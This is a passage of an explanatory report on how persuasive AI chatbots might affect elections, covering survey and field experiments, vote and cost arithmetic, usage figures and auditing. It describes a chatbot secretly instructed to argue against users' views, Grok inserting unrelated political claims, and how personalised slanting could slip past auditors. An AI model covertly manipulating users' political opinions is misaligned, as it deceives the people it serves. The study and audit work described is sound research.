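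A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked to a model in favour were 22.7 points more supportive afterwards than those who talked to a model against, or about 11 points for each model. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. These effects are much larger than the one for Harris and Trump, even allowing for the small sample.

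### Why a famous candidate is harder to sell

One reason is that voters already know a lot about candidates in a big race. Suppose, as a crude model, that a person's opinion is the average of everything they have heard on a subject, with each item scored from 0 to 100. Someone who has heard 200 things about a candidate, averaging 30, then hears 20 new ones from a chatbot, averaging 80. The opinion rises to

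(200 × 30 + 20 × 80) / 220 ≈ 34.5,

a gain of 4.5 points. If the same person had heard only 20 things about a ballot measure, also averaging 30, the same conversation would raise the opinion to 55.

This would help explain why the American effect was so small. In 2024 Trump was a former president and Harris the sitting vice president, while Carney and Nawrocki were both running for elected office for the first time. But the Canadian results don't fully fit this explanation, because Poilievre, a member of parliament for two decades, gained at least as much from a chatbot that supported him as Carney did. Part of that gain may have come from people learning things they disliked about Carney, but the experiment can't show this.

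Party loyalty is another obstacle, because a person can accept that a candidate has a good housing policy, like the candidate slightly more, and still vote for the other party. Lisa Argyle told Science News that the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own candidate. On a policy question, there is no rival candidate competing for the person's support.

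### Votes as a product

A campaign's gain from a persuasive chatbot depends on four numbers:

votes gained = voters × share who have the conversation × effect on vote choice × share of the effect left on election day.

Here is an example with invented inputs. An electorate has 1,000,000 voters, 2% of them talk to the chatbot, the conversation raises the candidate's vote among them by 3 percentage points, and 40% of that survives until election day. Then

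1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 240 votes.

The 40% resembles what was left of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions after one month. The other inputs are only for illustration. Changing one at a time gives:

| Input | Low value | Votes | High value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who have the conversation | 0.2% | 24 | 10% | 1,200 |
| Effect on vote choice | 1 point | 80 | 10 points | 800 |
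| Share of the effect left | 14% | 84 | 100% | 600 |

The chatbot gains about 3 votes if all three values are low and 10,000 if all three are high. That range is too wide for a forecast, but the calculation still helps identify which assumption a frightening or reassuring claim depends on.

The before-and-after changes measured by Lin and colleagues would alter the estimate of 240 votes. The American changes of 1.4 and 2.1 points would give between 112 and 168 votes, and the Canadian changes of 5.0 and 7.2 points would give between 400 and 576. These changes were measured without a neutral control group, so they may include some drift that would have happened anyway.

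The margin between the candidates decides an election. Each voter who switches from candidate B to candidate A moves the margin by two votes, because B loses one and A gains one, so 240 switchers move it by 480. Persuading a supporter of A to vote instead of staying at home moves it by one vote, as does persuading a supporter of B not to vote.

The formula also assumes that the people who talk to the chatbot are as persuadable as the people in the survey, which is unlikely. Suppose only B's supporters can switch and they make up half of the survey sample. An average effect of 3 points across the sample is then an effect of 6 points among B's supporters. If 80% of the people who click on candidate A's chatbot support A, only 4,000 of the 20,000 conversations are with people who could switch, and the gain falls from 240 votes to 96.

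### Receiving a message and accepting it

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then deciding whether to accept it. The idea comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book on public opinion. Survey experiments measure acceptance, because researchers pay participants to receive the message.

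Two experiments measured the second step. In December 2024, 5,198 Americans either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for immigrants without legal status, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing the same side as the chatbot, or watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or an AI.

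The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 people and three issues. The chatbot was no better than the advertisements at winning people over, and it did slightly worse on the five-point scale. Newer models have since outperformed advertisements. In the benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, the models raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advertisement tested earlier.

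To cost the first step, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each with the cost of running the model. Offering a $1 payment brought this down to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific cost $2.39. They assumed that a conversation wins 5 lasting supporters per hundred people, roughly what they had measured a month after the first experiment. The cost per persuaded voter is then

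$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74 on Meta, and $2.39 / 0.05 ≈ $48 on Prolific.

The researchers estimated that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter. A YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip costs about 5 cents per showing at election prices. The researchers assumed that it works far less well in real life than in a survey. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain, and the median answer was 14% and the lowest 1%. They used the lowest answer, which reduces a 5-point effect to 0.05 points, so the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

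The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on this choice, because the chatbot's own effect was not discounted. With the experts' median of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter ($0.05 / 0.007), far less than any chatbot in the study. If the same 14% applied to the chatbot, its cost would be between $340 and $530. Even if advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect, a conversation has to keep at least 48% of its own to be cheaper on Prolific, and 74% for the unpaid Meta conversations.

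Some difference in the discount is fair because someone who types a reply to a chatbot is paying attention, while many people look away from an advertisement. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their Prolific participants engaged more willingly than people recruited on Meta, and their cheapest Meta figures count anyone who wrote a single message. The "persuaded voters" had changed their view of a policy, not necessarily their vote. I would put little weight on the claim that chatbots are cheaper, and more on the raw prices. Showing an advertisement once costs 5 cents, while a conversation costs at least $2.39, nearly fifty times as much.

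### Exposure against persuasiveness

Those prices support the doubts raised by Velez and by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who question whether many people would have long political conversations with a chatbot without being paid. If few would, the number of people exposed limits AI's effect more than its persuasiveness does.

Doubling either the persuasive effect or the share of voters who talk to a campaign's chatbot doubles the votes in the formula, but the share could plausibly vary far more. The best combination of model and instructions in spring 2025 moved policy opinions by about 16 points, less than double the average of 9.4. The share of voters could be 0.1% or 10%, a hundredfold difference. Better data on exposure would therefore help forecast AI's influence more than another comparison of models would.

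Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend the argument beyond chatbots in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect AI mostly to reinforce what people already read and do. They also expect that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They expect the largest political effects to come from AI making it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and from governments that control AI's development, which may build their own narratives into it.

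The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* reviews evidence from the 2024 elections and similarly concludes that AI's effect on their outcomes has been overestimated, partly because mass persuasion is inherently difficult. This evidence is reassuring about 2024, but campaigns then had weaker models and little experience using them.

### Close races and cheap conversations

The sceptical case is weakest in a very close race. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes out of about six million. If 269 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, Bush would have lost. With the invented 3-point effect and 40% durability, a campaign would need 269 / (0.03 × 0.40) ≈ 22,400 conversations to switch that many, or one with 0.4% of voters. At the recruitment prices above, these conversations would cost between $54,000 and $82,000, which is a trivial sum in a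 presidential race.

Changing the result in Georgia in 2020, where the margin was just under 12,000 votes out of about five million, would have taken about 490,000 conversations. These would cost less than $2 million, which a campaign could afford, but it would struggle to find enough participants. In the paid Meta campaign, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to all of Georgia's voters would produce about 44,000 conversations, less than a tenth of the number needed. The same rate would have produced enough conversations in Florida in 2000, but nobody knew beforehand that the margin there would be 537 votes. A campaign preparing for such a result would have to pay for conversations in every state that might be close.

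Text messages may give campaigns a cheaper way to start conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and that volunteers use texting platforms to hold two-way conversations with voters. If a text costs 2 cents and one recipient in a hundred gets into a real discussion, a million texts would cost $20,000 and start 10,000 discussions. At ten minutes each, those discussions would take volunteers nearly 1,700 hours, while a chatbot at 5 cents a conversation could handle them all for $500.

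AI removes the labour of persuading people by text but does little about the 99 people who ignore the message. It could make that problem worse if every campaign, charity and company started texting at once and people stopped answering strangers. The saved labour would matter most to campaigns with many phone numbers and few volunteers.

### Turnout, and rivals with the same technology

A campaign can also use a chatbot to get its own supporters to vote. In the American experiment, supporters who talked to a model arguing for their own candidate rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked to a model arguing for the rival. Among supporters who had not initially rated their likelihood at 100%, the difference was 4 points for Trump's supporters and 5 for Harris's. In Canada there was no significant effect overall, and in Poland the effect appeared only among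 Trzaskowski's supporters.

Mobilisation has two practical advantages. Supporters are the people most likely to open their own candidate's chatbot, and the campaign can talk to them the day before the vote, so the effect has little time to fade. If 20,000 supporters have that conversation and it raises their turnout by 2 points, the candidate gains 400 votes, nearly as much as the 480-vote change in the margin from persuading 240 opponents. This estimate is probably too high, though, because saying that you are more likely to vote is much easier than voting. The institute's petition experiments did measure a real action, but one that takes far less effort than voting.

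Competition from a rival chatbot would reduce the effect. If B's chatbot is as persuasive as A's and reaches three quarters as many people, A's gain of 240 votes shrinks to 60. This cancellation cannot explain the near-zero average effects in Kalla and Broockman, because the treatment and control groups in a field experiment are exposed to the same rival campaign. However, when people already receive many messages from all sides, each extra one may have less effect.

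The effects of rival chatbots cancel out only if the two sides are evenly matched. This is least likely in elections that get little attention, such as votes on local ballot measures, where voters know few facts and one side may have little or no campaign. If B had no chatbot, A would keep all 240 votes.

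## November 2026: an eight-week field experiment, and how often people discuss politics with chatbots

A common objection to survey experiments is that their paid participants are a captive audience, and that people who choose what to discuss with a chatbot might rarely hear a political argument from it. Velez, Julian Nikolovski of Columbia University and Joshua Kalla of Yale, who all work independently of the institute, tested this objection in a study released on 25 November 2026. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about one policy.

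### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Those who entered the experiment were more likely than registered voters in those states overall to be Democrats (51.5% against 39.3%) and to have voted in 2024 (83% against 72%).

The chatbot worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and voice. It normally ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, but users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks, participants got used to it by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

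On 4 August, software randomly assigned 1,422 people to covert persuasion. For the next eight weeks, their chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when there was a natural opening. Another 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have a single conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and 514 of them took the survey. Everyone else who took the survey chatted about autumn.

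The researchers chose basic income because it should be an easy subject for a covert persuader. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about jobs, bills or automation.

### One conversation against eight weeks

Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. On the five-point scale, the effects were 0.05 and 0.49 points.

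To make these numbers easier to interpret, Velez and colleagues treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a vote, counting support as a yes and every other answer as a no. Covert persuasion shifted this imaginary vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The interval for covert persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the yes-or-no result is consistent with no effect and with one large enough to decide many elections. The 0.034 estimate is more precise because it uses three questions and the full scale.

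The open conversation had a large effect on voters recruited from official registers rather than from a survey website, which supports part of what the institute found. But the same two models had bigger effects in a pilot with 1,000 people on Prolific, where a single conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Survey volunteers may be easier to persuade, or the voters' opinions may have become firmer after they answered questions about basic income every week for two months.

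### How rarely the subject came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the subject at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then changed the chatbot for all participants, adding an economic news story to its daily digest and suggested economic topics to its home page. This brought the share to 60% by the end of the experiment, an increase that would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks.

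Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or a little over two per person. According to an automatic classifier, the chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person. When it was supposed to oppose basic income, it tended to describe the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%. There would have been fewer chances with other political subjects. The war in Iran appeared in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

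### Adjusting for exposure

The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never heard an argument. Assignment to that group raised the share who heard at least one by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. If the instruction had no effect on the others, the average effect on people who heard an argument because of it was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

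That is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If rarity alone explained the small effect, each exposed person would have moved by 0.36, and the group average would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18. The measured effect was less than a fifth of that, and even the top of its interval, 0.069, is far below 0.18.

Length probably explains some of the remaining gap. The chatbot's sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words in the median covert conversation, compared with 212 in the median open one. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, a quarter of the words would produce an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, close to the measured 0.07. The experiment doesn't show that persuasion rises this way, but the institute has found that conversations with more factual claims tend to persuade more, so a weak effect from two sentences is unsurprising.

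The effects also had different amounts of time to fade. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. In the institute's 2025 work, about 40% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded equally fast, it would fall from 0.36 to 0.14, and the expected average for a group in which half the people were exposed would be about 0.07 instead of 0.18. A month is probably too long, because of the people who encountered the subject, nearly half did so for the first time in the last three weeks.

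The data fit this explanation. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect adjusted for exposure was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the figure for the whole group but only two fifths of 0.36. The researchers did not randomise when openings arose, so this evidence is suggestive at best. They had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

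Covert persuasion evidently can work when people spend a whole conversation on the subject, as they did in an earlier test on the same platform. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion 0.17 standard deviations further than the balanced one. About 0.10 of that remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the remaining 0.03 was indistinguishable from zero.

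Velez and colleagues give another reason to think the messages themselves were weak. To predict who would encounter the subject most often, they replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instruction. The third of participants predicted to encounter it most went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but opinions in the top third moved no further.

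This test could easily have missed a real difference. An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations, at 1.2 conversations per person, is about 0.03 per conversation. The top third should therefore have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third, too little to detect reliably in a sample of this size.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it (by 0.11 each). Each of these differences is about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

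These drawbacks are small for a very restrained instruction, but the gain was equally small. Open persuasion was far more noticeable, scoring 1.55 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn on trying to persuade and 1.28 higher on bias. A company that pushed harder for a bigger effect would presumably get scores closer to these.

Whether users would leave is less certain. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave annoyed users a reason to stay. Outside the study, they could switch to a competitor without losing a payment.

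### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Their evidence is good for the threat they tested, in which a company quietly changes one instruction in a popular chatbot. They picked a favourable subject, paid people to use the chatbot and added features to create openings for persuasion, but still found very little effect. The effect would probably be smaller on a polarising issue.

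A determined company, however, could use methods that the experiment did not test. The researchers studied one issue, gave the chatbot a written instruction but no persuasion training, and limited it to a sentence or two. They also told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. A company could slant answers on many subjects at once, or favour some news sources over others, without changing the subject.

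A small effect also matters more when it reaches many people. The 1-point shift is an average that already includes people who never encountered the subject, so estimating the votes shifted only requires multiplying it by the number of voters who use the chatbot. If 20% of a million voters used it, the shift would be 2,000 votes, compared with 240 for the hypothetical campaign chatbot that only 2% of voters talked to. This comparison favors the covert company, because the 1-point shift is not statistically different from zero and many users would already agree with the company's side.

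The larger gap in the argument concerns persuaders who act openly. A campaign can text voters, advertise a chatbot that argues for its candidate, or have a bot reply to people in an online forum. It still has to get people to respond, and the field experiment did not measure how many would. For those who do respond, the 21-point result is a better guide than the 1-point result. The institute's researchers had also doubted whether people would pay attention, so the two groups disagree less than the title of the November paper might suggest. Survey experiments estimate the effect of a persuasive conversation, and they overstate the risk only if someone treats that estimate as a forecast for the whole electorate.

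### How often people bring up politics

Users can also start political conversations themselves, so a persuader doesn't always have to raise the subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of them, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

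Velez and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that opportunities to persuade are rare. On their own platform, roughly 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterm elections.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published eight days after the paper, reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day, 3 November, touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September. Persuasion on Election Day also has no time to fade before people vote.

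*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May 2026, had already found a smaller rise around primaries.

| Period in 2026 | Subject | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics as the main topic | 0.5% |
| 21–27 September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| 21–27 September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
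| 3 November | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| 3 November | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

The figure in the first row is much lower than the one in the second mainly because it counts only conversations primarily about politics. In states with a May primary, the share of such conversations rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that nearly half of political conversations ended in an explanation and only 3% in advice or a recommendation.

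These numbers come from one company, whose users are not typical. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in March and April 2026 found that about 4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week.

Measuring political use as a share of conversations can also make it look rarer than it is. If election questions made up 0.51% of everyone's conversations and arose at random, a person with 100 conversations would have a 40% chance of asking at least one (1 − 0.9949¹⁰⁰). But some people ask many such questions and most ask none, so surveys are a better way to count the people who ask them.

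### Who asks, and for what

In October, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to Van Green's (2026) report for the Pew Research Center, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, gives more detail from this survey of 5,273 people. The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. Of these users, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they heard or read elsewhere, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote.

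About 3% of adults (40% of 8%) had asked a chatbot for help with deciding, which is more than Claude's 0.01% of conversations might suggest. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in an earlier survey, in May, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Some may not have followed through, and the two surveys asked different questions.

There is plenty of room for this use to grow. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily.

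Velez and colleagues argue that the users who bring up politics are probably those who follow it most closely, and that such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. That may be true of someone who wants to argue about immigration, but it is less convincing for a voter who has never heard of either candidate for a local judgeship. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh their options or choose for them in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters also start with the least information in these contests.

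Some people do ask chatbots about prominent races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude for strategic options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, hoping to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. This was very different from the covert experiment, because Taylor had asked for advice and stated a goal. But a chatbot that gave many voters the same advice could affect a close race without anyone instructing it to persuade.

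### What campaigns did in 2026

Velez and colleagues cite a July 2026 New York Times report that some politicians have started trying to change what chatbots say about them. This avoids the difficulty of getting voters' attention, because the voters have already asked the chatbot a question. The researchers note that biased sources might have larger effects than their hidden instruction did, but they did not test this.

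There is less evidence on campaigns that use AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. In their 2026 work with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that some campaigns were doing this, but there seem to be no public figures on how many voters replied or how long they kept talking. Those figures would do more to settle the captive-attention objection than another survey experiment. A campaign could produce even better evidence by randomly choosing which voters to text, then surveying both the voters it texted and those it didn't.

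Anthropic's figures on misuse do not fill this gap. Its rules forbid using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, and in September about 0.002% of American conversations, or about five in the sample, broke its election rules. But this figure covers only the consumer app, and a campaign that wanted to text thousands of voters would more likely connect its own software directly to a model or download an open one.

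### Checking chatbots from outside

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so regular audits could detect a sudden political slant. In an audit, outsiders send a chatbot a fixed set of questions and examine the answers. People may notice crude attempts without an audit. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and newspapers reported it the same month.

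A subtle instruction would take more work to find. If a chatbot raises basic income in 3.4% of conversations, an auditor who samples ordinary conversations at random needs about 87 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it once (1 − 0.966⁸⁷ ≈ 0.95). The auditor would need only about 26 conversations with an opening, because the chatbot in the experiment raised basic income in 11% of those. A single mention would not prove that the chatbot had been instructed, because an ordinary chatbot might also bring up basic income when someone asks about automation. The auditor would have to send the same questions many times and compare the answers with those from an earlier version or a rival model.

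Personalisation would make detection harder. The experimental chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor who pooled the answers to both kinds of user might conclude that it was balanced, and one who used a new account might never trigger the instruction. Auditors would need to pose as users with different political views, and use each test account long enough for the chatbot to learn those views.

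Existing audits mostly check whether answers are correct and complete. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested how well AI platforms answer practical questions from voters. According to Lee, ChatGPT and Google's AI made no factual errors. But CyberScoop reports that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time, and that answers linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time. Other testing did find errors. The day before the midterms, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

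An answer that leaves out a candidate could affect a vote even if it contains no false claims and isn't meant to persuade. A fact-checker who scored only the statements in the answer would miss the omission, but auditors can catch it by comparing each answer with the official ballot. Auditing a campaign's texting bot is harder, because outsiders cannot question it until it contacts them. Auditors could register phone numbers with several campaigns, reply as voters with different views, and publish the messages they receive.
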